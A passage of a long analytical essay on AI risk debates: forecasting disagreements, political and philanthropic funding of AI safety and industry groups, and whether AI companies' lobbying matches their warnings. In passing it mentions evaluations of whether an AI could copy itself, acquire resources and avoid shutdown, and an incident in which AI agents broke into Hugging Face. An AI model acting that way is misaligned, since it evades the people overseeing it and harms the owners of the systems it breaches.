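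The Forecasting Research Institute got closer to a test in 2023, when it had 22 people who disagreed about AI work on their disagreement for several weeks. The concerned participants were experts on the subject. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting political and economic events and no particular stake in AI. The institute published the results of this adversarial collaboration in 2024, with funding from Open Philanthropy.

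At the end, the concerned group gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

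When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or in well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The two groups almost agree over that period, although their estimates for this century differ by a factor of more than 150. They seem to disagree largely about how fast things will happen and how well societies will adapt, and financial interests would be an odd explanation for that pattern. The superforecasters' scepticism didn't come from industry money. The experts' concern is harder to classify, because some of them worked on AI risk for a living. We also can't tell from either group's stubbornness whether its members were holding on to a good model of the world or to a position they had already taken.

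Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey in which the institute asked forecasters to estimate some risks on the assumption that AI progresses in a specified way. Such estimates help show why two people disagree about a risk. If they agree once they both assume fast progress, their disagreement is about how fast AI will progress; otherwise, it is about what powerful AI would do.

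Sociologists offer another explanation, which concerns confidence more than opinion. Donald MacKenzie studied nuclear missile guidance systems and found that the engineers who built and tested them doubted their accuracy more than people one step away, such as managers who relied on the results. The engineers had seen how the numbers were produced. MacKenzie called this dip in doubt just outside the laboratory the "certainty trough".

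O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this idea for AI. They found that 51% of researchers considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, 24% did not, and 25% chose neither answer. But a field can be divided even if each researcher in it is certain. In the forecasts from Murphy and colleagues' panel, roughly half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. This shows that experts do have doubts, but not that doubt is greatest among those closest to the technology. The interviews from 2025 suggest the opposite about explosive growth, since the academics were the more doubtful group.

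If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, chief executives and investors are in the trough. They hear about the experiments from the people who ran them, and then have to persuade a board or a Senate committee. We would expect them to sound surer than their own researchers, whether they were predicting catastrophe or dismissing it, even if they owned no shares.

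## Who pays each side, and how to count the money

Groups that spend money on American politics must disclose a good deal about it, but no law makes AI researchers disclose what their shares are worth. Each side uses the groups' disclosures against the other. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a vast fund behind AI safety. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, investors and executives. Both totals draw on public information, but neither measures how much anyone spent on arguing about AI.

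### What the records leave out

Accusers mostly rely on four kinds of US record.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Election filings | Who gave to a super PAC, and whom the super PAC paid | The people behind a nonprofit that gives, and anyone the paid company pays in turn |
| Lobbying reports | A company's total for each quarter, its lobbyists and the subjects they raised | Which side the company took, and how much it spent on each subject |
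| Nonprofit tax returns | Yearly income, spending, top salaries and grants to other groups | Usually the donors' names, and anything very recent |
| Grant databases | Recipients, amounts, dates and stated purposes | Grants the funder prefers not to publish |

Lobbying reports are the hardest source to use in this debate. Google files one total for all its federal lobbying, which covers tax and competition law as well as AI. The big technology companies' totals add up to a large sum, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it went to lobbying on AI.

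A single year's tax return can give a misleading picture of a group's funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Accounting rules can put a grant like that into the first year's income. The group would then look rich in that year's return and short of money in the next.

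The most common mistake is counting the same money more than once. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a nonprofit, the nonprofit passes $8 million to a super PAC, and the super PAC spends $6 million on advertisements. Adding the three records gives $24 million, although the donor gave only $10 million and only $6 million paid for anything voters could see. Including another $50 million that the donor has promised but not yet given would inflate the total to $74 million.

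### Two new companies in Delaware

The super PAC network Leading the Future moved its money through several of these steps. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter election-money rules, traced them in a May complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, their venture firm, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna supplied nearly all of the money. Leading the Future had reported no election advertising of its own, but it financed American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. Each had received $20 million by November, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

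American Mission and Think Big then each paid more than 90% of what they spent to a single company, Summit Ridge Media Group for American Mission and Lantern Production Consultants for Think Big. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website. Yet American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and even bank fees. A new company with no public presence is unlikely to do all of that itself, so it presumably hires other firms.

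By late October The Intercept had traced more than $30 million through the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) lists $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and $21.3 million through Lantern, a total of $38.7 million. The Intercept has a conflict of interest because it has been suing OpenAI since 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles.

The arrangement conceals who received the money, but the donors' names are public. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants may not want to be seen working for an unpopular cause, or for both parties at once. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC does not have enough commissioners to rule on the complaint. If the watchdog is right, voters have lost information the law entitles them to, but the hidden names would add little to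 the charge that industry money supports critics of AI regulation, because the filings already show that.

The donors' total may be too high, though, because one gift can appear in the database twice. FEC rules attribute a donation from a partnership, and from some companies, to the owners as well as the firm. Campaign Legal Center lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million from their firm and $25 million from the Brockmans, for a total of $125 million. Gage lists the same gifts without the firm's $50 million, for a total of $75 million.

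The network's bank balance fits the $75 million figure much better than the $125 million one. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, which would leave $23 million of the lower figure or $73 million of the higher. Published figures for what the network still held in October range from just over $20 million to $34 million. If the lower figure is right, Campaign Legal Center's $180 million for the whole industry is probably about $50 million too high as well.

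Leading the Future also has a nonprofit branch, Build American AI, which was behind the influencer offers described earlier and does not have to name its donors. It announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy, according to a CNBC report quoted by Pixel Envy.

### Anthropic's money on the "safety" side

The main network opposing Leading the Future also gets much of its money from an AI company. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports three super PACs and does not have to name its donors. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs. Most published comparisons count this money as "safety" spending, but Campaign Legal Center's $180 million figure for industry money includes Anthropic's contributions along with Andreessen's.

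Both classifications are defensible. Public First wants binding rules for the leading developers, which Leading the Future opposes, so the two are on different sides of a policy dispute. But any total of political spending by AI companies and their owners has to include Anthropic's.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* quotes a spokesperson saying that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". The first $20 million it gave Public First Action was supposed to pay for educating the public about AI policy. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's offices, staff and educational work, the group can save other donors' money for elections.

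By Koltai's figures, Public First Action passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. If it kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* had earlier traced at least $5.5 million to donors whom the public cannot identify, and called this ironic for a group that demands transparency from AI companies. The criticism is more telling because Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, has received funding from Coefficient.

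The three super PACs also pay one another. Public First had reported spending $4.4 million, of which $4.3 million went to the other two. Adding up the spending of all three would count that $4.3 million twice.

The "safety" column also includes donors who have little in common with Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance, one of the groups that set out to punish candidates close to the industry, gets money from AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. The last two represent people whose work AI might change or replace, so professional self-interest may account for a small part of these totals. Chris Larsen, who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funds another allied group.

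### Why the election totals disagree

By 6 November, industry-aligned super PACs had spent $27.9 million on the 2026 elections, and safety and populist super PACs had spent $44.4 million. Gage takes these figures from a tracker that Transformer runs, but they rest on FEC filings that anyone can check. Other published totals are quite different. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported $48 million for the safety side three weeks earlier, although that side's total presumably did not fall before election day. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gave $50.7 million for the two main networks, but counted only the primaries.

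| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $27.9 million | Super PAC spending for or against candidates, industry side | Gage |
| $44.4 million | The same for safety and populist groups | Gage |
| $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors | Curi |
| $50.7 million | Primary spending by Leading the Future and Public First | Sledge |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies and their leaders, including Anthropic, whether or not the recipients have spent them | Campaign Legal Center |

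Curi's total is higher than Gage's mainly because it includes gifts from individuals. People can give limited sums directly to a candidate, and super PAC totals leave these out. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees gave most to Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, both of whom had written state AI laws. Staff at Coefficient and several safety groups also gave to them.

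The Delaware figures differ for another reason. Leading the Future's two affiliates had paid $38.7 million to their companies by October, more than the whole industry side's $27.9 million in November. The smaller figure includes only spending that supports or attacks a named candidate. A super PAC can also pay for consultants, websites and general overheads, which it reports elsewhere in its filings.

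Reported spending totals can also differ for a single race. Leading the Future's network spent $3.2 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina according to FEC records, but $4.8 million according to press reports.

Safety and populist super PACs outspent the industry's by about 1.6 to 1 in this election, but it would be misleading to describe this as citizens outspending AI companies. The comparison depends more on how Public First Action is classified than on anything else in the filings. Counting the $24.3 million it gave its super PACs as industry money would put the industry ahead by roughly $52 million to $20 million. That would overstate the industry's spending, since the donors are undisclosed and may include people with no connection to Anthropic.

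### What the campaigns bought

Very few of the ads tried to change anyone's mind about AI. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. The same donors paid for Think Big ads that praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and American Mission ads that promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also ran ads that seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on who would be watching.

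Ads that never mention AI cannot have taught voters to fear or welcome it. The donors could hope to make members of Congress grateful for their support or nervous about their opposition. The ads are therefore poor evidence that money from either side manufactured public opinion, and better evidence that both networks wanted access to legislators.

The silence may also have been prudent. Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC. Guardrails wants AI money to hurt the candidates who receive it, so it had a reason to ask the question that way. Still, the networks behaved as though they believed something similar. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

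The two networks spent the most on the primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where they put $21.3 million into supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put Leading the Future's spending against him at $8.2 million. If the two counts are comparable, his supporters spent more than his opponents and still lost. But Leading the Future gained little from its victory, because the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

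Leading the Future lost all three close general-election races it entered, including Graham's. It won mostly in safe seats, where its help was probably unnecessary. One exception was Florida's 25th district, where it backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz and Public First backed the Republican he beat. Wiener was among Public First's winning Democrats. The groups that attacked industry-friendly candidates beat all 11 of their targets in a very good year for Democrats.

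These win rates reflect whom each group chose to back more than what its money achieved. A committee can win every race by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Spending might also work without winning any race, if a legislator drops an AI bill because she saw what happened to Bores. Curi's interviews with safety donors suggest many gave because they feared this. Election filings don't record bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the vote, which could deter other legislators.

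### What the largest safety donor pays for

Election spending is small compared with what donors give to AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into the field). Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

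These are promises of money, and recipients may take years to spend them. The post names four large AI grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Research on aligning AI with human intentions |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Technical safety research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Data and tests of AI progress |
| An institute led by Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to start | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety |

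The four grants total at least $308 million, and none of them mainly funds advocacy. If Coefficient made all four in 2026, research and data account for at least 30% of the year's expected total. The post does not itemise the rest, and the three categories it adds up don't obviously include Coefficient's work on AI policy, which has its own head in Washington. The published totals may therefore omit some of the grants closest to advocacy, so we cannot calculate advocacy's share from them.

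An organisation that tries to detect deception in a model does very different work from one that asks Congress to ban the model. Critics who count both as "doomer" spending make the political campaign look many times larger than it is. The line between research and advocacy is blurred, though, since a campaigner can quote Epoch's data in a leaflet, and a training programme may produce a researcher one year and a lobbyist the next.

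The figures support the claim that a few people have enormous influence over the field. Coefficient now requires fewer approvals for each grant, and a typical one needs active agreement from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve Tsimerman's $10 million. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, accepts much of what the critics say about dependence. He told Smith (2026), in the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that safety organisations such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He also thinks philanthropy should back causes that have a strong ethical argument but that most voters would not support. Someone who calls AI safety an elite project could fairly quote him.

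### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt produced the best-known total for the safety side. It was more than $1 billion when Fortune (2025) reported on David Sacks's use of it, and $2.879 billion in October 2026. A reader could easily take that to mean donors have spent that much on a campaign against AI.

Coefficient's own figures allow a rough check on how much of a total that size could be money already given.

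| Part of $2.879 billion | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI commitments in 2024 and 2025 | $519 million | Promised, and partly spent |
| Coefficient's expected AI commitments in 2026 | About $1 billion | Partly projected |
| Everything else | About $1.36 billion | Earlier years, other donors, transfers between funders or further projections |

So the largest donor can account for about half of the sum, but only if one includes grants it had not yet made in October. The total had also grown by up to $1.9 billion in eleven months, considerably more than Coefficient expected to commit to AI in all of 2026, so the increase probably isn't all new spending by the same donor. Some of the remainder surely comes from other donors, since Jaan Tallinn and others have funded safety work for years. But when one funder gives to another that makes its own grants, both will list the money,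 so adding their figures counts it twice.

The total also covers more than advocacy. Fortune described the earlier version as money for efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, which includes research. Even if we exclude all projections, the $519 million from 2024 and 2025 went largely to technical work, security and training, according to Coefficient. Campaign spending must therefore be well below $2.879 billion, though the published figures don't allow a more exact estimate.

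### The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion

The Bull Moose Project's total is easier to examine and much less reliable. The group says that a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic has already "deployed" $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It is not a neutral source. Pixel Envy noted that the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees.

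| Component | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's grants | $3.9 billion | Grants for every cause since it began |
| Other donors' giving | About $2 billion | Gifts and political donations, many with no stated link to AI |
| Pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders | $37.8 billion | The estimated value of shares they have promised to give away |

The $3.9 billion includes grants that have nothing to do with AI, since Coefficient is a major funder of global health and farm animal welfare. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives nearly the same figure for Coefficient's lifetime donations. (Smith puts the total at $7 billion, perhaps because he includes more recent or unpublished grants.) Coefficient's AI commitments in 2024 and 2025 equal about 13% of the $3.9 billion. Earlier AI grants would raise that share, but AI was not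 Coefficient's main cause in those years either. Berger's comparisons with the Gates Foundation imply that Coefficient gave away $800 million to $1 billion in 2025, so AI safety received between 35% and 44% of its giving that year. The share should be about half in 2026.

The rest of the $5.9 billion comes from donors such as Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Reed Hastings of Netflix and Sam Bankman-Fried. Bull Moose puts the network's political donations at $611 million, which would be about 10% of the $5.9 billion, and says that 99.8% went to Democrats. It counts a gift to a Democratic senator in full, whether or not the senator has ever mentioned AI. Party donations are a kind of advocacy, but Bull Moose gives no figure for how much of them concerned AI.

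The claim grew as the group publicised it. Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, rounded the sum up to $6 billion and said all of it was spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". According to the group's own summary, about nine-tenths of the money was not political giving. Some of it went to public health in poor countries.

The $37.8 billion, which makes up 86% of the "$43 billion machine", is a projection. Each of the seven co-founders has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and Transformer valued each pledge at about $5.4 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time. If the share price halved, so would the value of the pledges. The pledges don't require the founders to support AI safety, and Bull Moose has no way of knowing how much of the money they will spend on it.

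People make the same mistake about opponents of data centres. Blackmon, in *More Foreign Funding For Data Center Oppo Revealed*, repeats a claim that the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss gave nearly $14 million to four groups that called for a moratorium. More than half went to the Indivisible Project, a progressive group, and $2.1 million went to the Sierra Club. Both campaign on many subjects. The total a donor gave to an organisation that signed a letter reflects how well funded the organisation is, but it shows very little about how much was spent on the letter.

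### Safety grants that depend on AI share prices

Neither total shows where the money will come from next, which may be the more serious problem. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion of new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if the new donors gave away 10% a year, that would be about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Smith says the two main channels for this money will probably be Coefficient and OpenAI's foundation. Berger said he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring, and that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

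One reason Coefficient gives for spending faster is that safety groups need time to hire and expand before a possible influx of new money. If the listings disappoint, groups that doubled their staff in expectation of that money will have to shrink.

Coefficient may also depend on Anthropic's shares more directly. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of the company who was calling for a congressional investigation, alleged on X that the Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and made up most of its portfolio. The claim is unverified. If it is right, the foundation gained more on this one investment in those 16 months than Coefficient has given away since it was founded. Spending a tenth of the holding each year would pay for most of Coefficient's expected AI grants in 2026. If the share price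 halved, that tenth would shrink by nearly $400 million a year.

Bass goes too far in concluding that METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is "on Anthropic's payroll" and that no group in this network can judge the company independently. METR's staff would not own the foundation's shares, and one critical evaluation would be unlikely to move the share price much. The foundation has a more serious conflict of interest because, like any large shareholder in Anthropic, it has a reason to prefer moderate rules to a ban.

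Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood, which OpenAI brought in after a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. In this case, the conflict of interest could make scrutiny harsher rather than softer, since a funder whose wealth is in Anthropic might be happy to see OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, embarrassed.

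A smaller group has a more direct connection. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its ratings. The article accepts that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly, but objects that medicine would require such a connection to be disclosed however harsh the results were. That seems right, because a reader cannot tell how much harsher a rating would have been if someone else had paid for it.

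One argument for leaving safety money in AI shares is that they should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when a donor who fears AI would most want money to spend. The argument is weaker for a donor who wants to slow AI down, because success would shrink the budget. OpenAI's foundation has the same problem on a larger scale. Its roughly $130 billion is mostly a 26% stake in OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and Berger names AI resilience as one of its main subjects.

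### Reading a motive from a donation

Funding records are good evidence of what a group can do. Redwood could investigate OpenAI's agents because somebody had been paying its researchers for years. The records can also suggest who has access, since a candidate who has just received millions of dollars of advertising will probably take a call from whoever paid for it. And they show dependence, such as when a group gets half its income from one donor. But they don't show why a donor gave, since the same donation is consistent with a bribe, a hope of profit or a sincere fear.

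A donation reveals little about the donor's motive. Jacob Eliosoff, one of the donors Curi interviewed, runs a cryptocurrency fund, is active in New York's effective altruism community, and has given to candidates of both parties who seem open to taking AI risk seriously. A hostile reader of the filings could present him as an investor buying influence or as someone acting for Moskovitz. Eliosoff says he started giving because he had seen Leading the Future raise money to intimidate politicians and did not want a repeat of what the crypto industry did in 2024. The dates of his donations could show whether his account is possible but could not confirm it.

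Brockman's case is similar. He had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million but withdrew it, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The second donation is missing from the filings, and someone who saw only that might think he had changed his mind about regulation, when he may only have wanted to end the conflict at work.

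## Whether AI companies lobby for the rules their warnings imply

A company's request for a particular law is easier to interpret than a donation, because outsiders can estimate what the law would cost the company. If AI companies warn of disaster in order to get regulation that favors them, we would expect them to ask for different laws than a company that sincerely feared disaster would.

### What capture and sincerity predict

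If a company warns about AI to shape regulation in its favor, we would expect it to back rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and to oppose both liability for harm its models do and any agency with the power to stop it. If it means its warnings, we would expect it to accept binding rules that substantially hurt its business, including oversight by such an agency.

A third possibility, listed in the table as avoidance, is close to what Yew and Judge describe. The company talks about danger, perhaps to impress recruits or investors, but wants as little regulation as it can get. It would praise regulation in general and then oppose or weaken each bill.

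| Measure | Capture | Sincerity | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule for firms of every size | Supports | Supports if it reduces the danger | Opposes |
| Strict rule for the largest firms only | Opposes | Supports | Opposes |
| Liability, and power to stop a model | Opposes | Accepts | Opposes |
| Mild disclosure rule | Supports | Supports, and asks for more | Supports if it replaces something stricter |
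| Requests made in private | Terms that burden rivals | The same as in public | Weaker terms than in public |

Support for a mild disclosure rule hardly helps to tell the three apart, and most of the rules the companies have endorsed are of that kind. Private requests are more informative, since a company earns no public credit for a request it keeps secret.

Even a sincere company may oppose a bill it thinks is badly drafted. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also believes the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders, which gives him a sincere reason as well as a financial one to resist rules that would severely weaken Anthropic. Opposition to one bill therefore proves little about a company's motives, and it is better to look at how the company behaves over several bills.

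### Who bears the cost of a safety rule

Suppose a law requires testing and paperwork that cost any developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million, so the larger firm has an advantage. But if legislators exempt firms that earn less than $500 million, the smaller firm pays nothing and has the advantage instead.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if every firm pays | Cost with the exemption |
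|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption does not help the firm in the middle row, which still pays a share of its revenue about 17 times as large as the giant's. An established company could therefore support an exemption for start-ups and still gain an advantage over the rivals most likely to catch up with it.

Other costs grow with the size of the firm. If a regulator holds back a model for a month, a company that expected the model to earn $12 billion a year loses about $1 billion in sales, while a rival with nothing ready to release loses nothing. Fines that rise with revenue also cost larger firms more. Because one law can protect the leading companies in some parts and hurt them in others, calling the whole law regulatory capture is usually too crude.

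The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June has an exemption of this kind. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Penalties would rise with worldwide revenue. On paper, Anthropic asked for a rule that would cover Anthropic but exempt its small rivals.

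### How four companies responded to five measures

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act ended up much like SB 53. The European Union's code of practice gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act. In 2025 Congress considered pre-empting state AI laws (overriding them with federal law) by stopping states from enforcing them for ten years, without putting any federal standard in their place.

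The table draws on the companies' letters, official submissions and public statements, and on press reports for entries marked "reportedly". A dash means the company took no prominent public position.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Sought amendments, then gave cautious approval | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Endorsed before passage | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | – | Called it a positive step after it passed |
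| RAISE Act | Criticised the bill, welcomed the final law | Welcomed the final law | – | – |
| EU AI Act and code | Signed the code | Lobbied to weaken the Act, signed the code | Sought an exemption for open-source software, signed the code with reservations | Lobbied on the Act, refused to sign the code |
| Pre-emption | Opposed the 2025 proposal, drafted a narrower one in 2026 | Asked the White House for relief from state laws | Asked for it | Reportedly lobbied for it |

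SB 1047 is the best test of the five because it would have given outsiders real power over the largest developers. OpenAI told Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. Meta said it would deter companies from releasing open models. Their opposition fits both capture and avoidance, since the bill exempted most small rivals. But if they wanted capture, they would probably have asked for a strict rule that also covered small firms, and the table lists no such request.

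Anthropic, by contrast, asked legislators in July 2024 to drop a planned state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It accepted that a developer could be liable after a catastrophe, but wanted courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain. Anthropic therefore resisted some outside control but accepted liability, and none of the three predictions neatly fits that combination. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, said that California should probably pass the bill.

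Endorsing SB 53 was a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic, because it already published a safety plan. It has since asked for more than SB 53 requires, which is some evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already make developers publish safety frameworks, and proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Coin Insider lists the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic backed in 2025, but omits that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill that June.

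Signatures on the European code are weak evidence too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the code is formally voluntary, while the AI Act binds companies whether they sign or not. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that signatories can count on "increased trust". A company could therefore sign simply to make its dealings with the regulator easier. Meta evidently thought this benefit didn't justify accepting the terms, and complained of legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the Act.

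The bargaining over the Act is better evidence, because much of it happened out of sight. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an essay whose author belongs to the safety community, says that OpenAI lobbied to water down the Act while publicly presenting itself as a supporter of regulation. We would expect that conduct from a company trying to avoid regulation. Meta sent policymakers 134 pages of suggestions for rewriting the Act. The essay also cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, which found that two-thirds of European legislators' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry and its trade associations, though the number of meetings doesn't show what anyone asked for.

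A company might sincerely want one strict national law to pre-empt fifty different state laws. It is harder to explain why a company that fears catastrophe would give up the state laws before a national one exists. OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 proposed relief from state bills for companies that entered a voluntary partnership with the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "far too blunt an instrument". The two companies' public positions on pre-emption were far apart, but a private document later made Anthropic's less clear.

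### Anthropic's private draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in" the June framework. Readers can therefore compare the two documents point by point.

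| Subject | Public framework, June | Private draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government should explore licensing them, and could rate them and assign them at random | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and the developer may pay them |
| Stopping a model | A range of options, from an agency with its own powers to one that must sue | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
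| State laws | Congress should override them only with rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier AI |
| Later changes | An agency reviews the scope every year and may issue rules | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

The spokesperson's description is partly true, since the framework listed court enforcement as an option. But where the framework left a choice open, the draft generally included the option that gave developers the most freedom. It also would have overridden state laws without meeting the framework's condition for doing so. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing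 over $1 billion in damage.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, but only the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators. Without standards, the lawyer Charlie Bullock argued, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

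These terms fit avoidance much better than an attempt to burden smaller rivals. The weak audits and the relief from state laws would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a federal government that had already targeted it, and quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. A sincere company could have that fear, but it would still have been putting its own safety from the government ahead of the public's safety from AI.

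Hashim, who criticized Anthropic's draft bill severely, thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research. A company that only wanted fewer obligations would have had little reason to add those provisions. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, after the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company promised to revise it. We can't know whether Anthropic would have changed anything if the draft had stayed secret.

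### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Six weeks later Amodei published a much stricter proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave five principles for a law on frontier AI:

1. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model once they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release or stop a training run.
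3. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with much the same access as employees.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
5. Models that reached certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security before going further.

The details come partly from *AI*, an investment-minded newsletter by Parekh (2026), who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs. Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train. A federal law would mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and obeying it would not protect a company from being sued.

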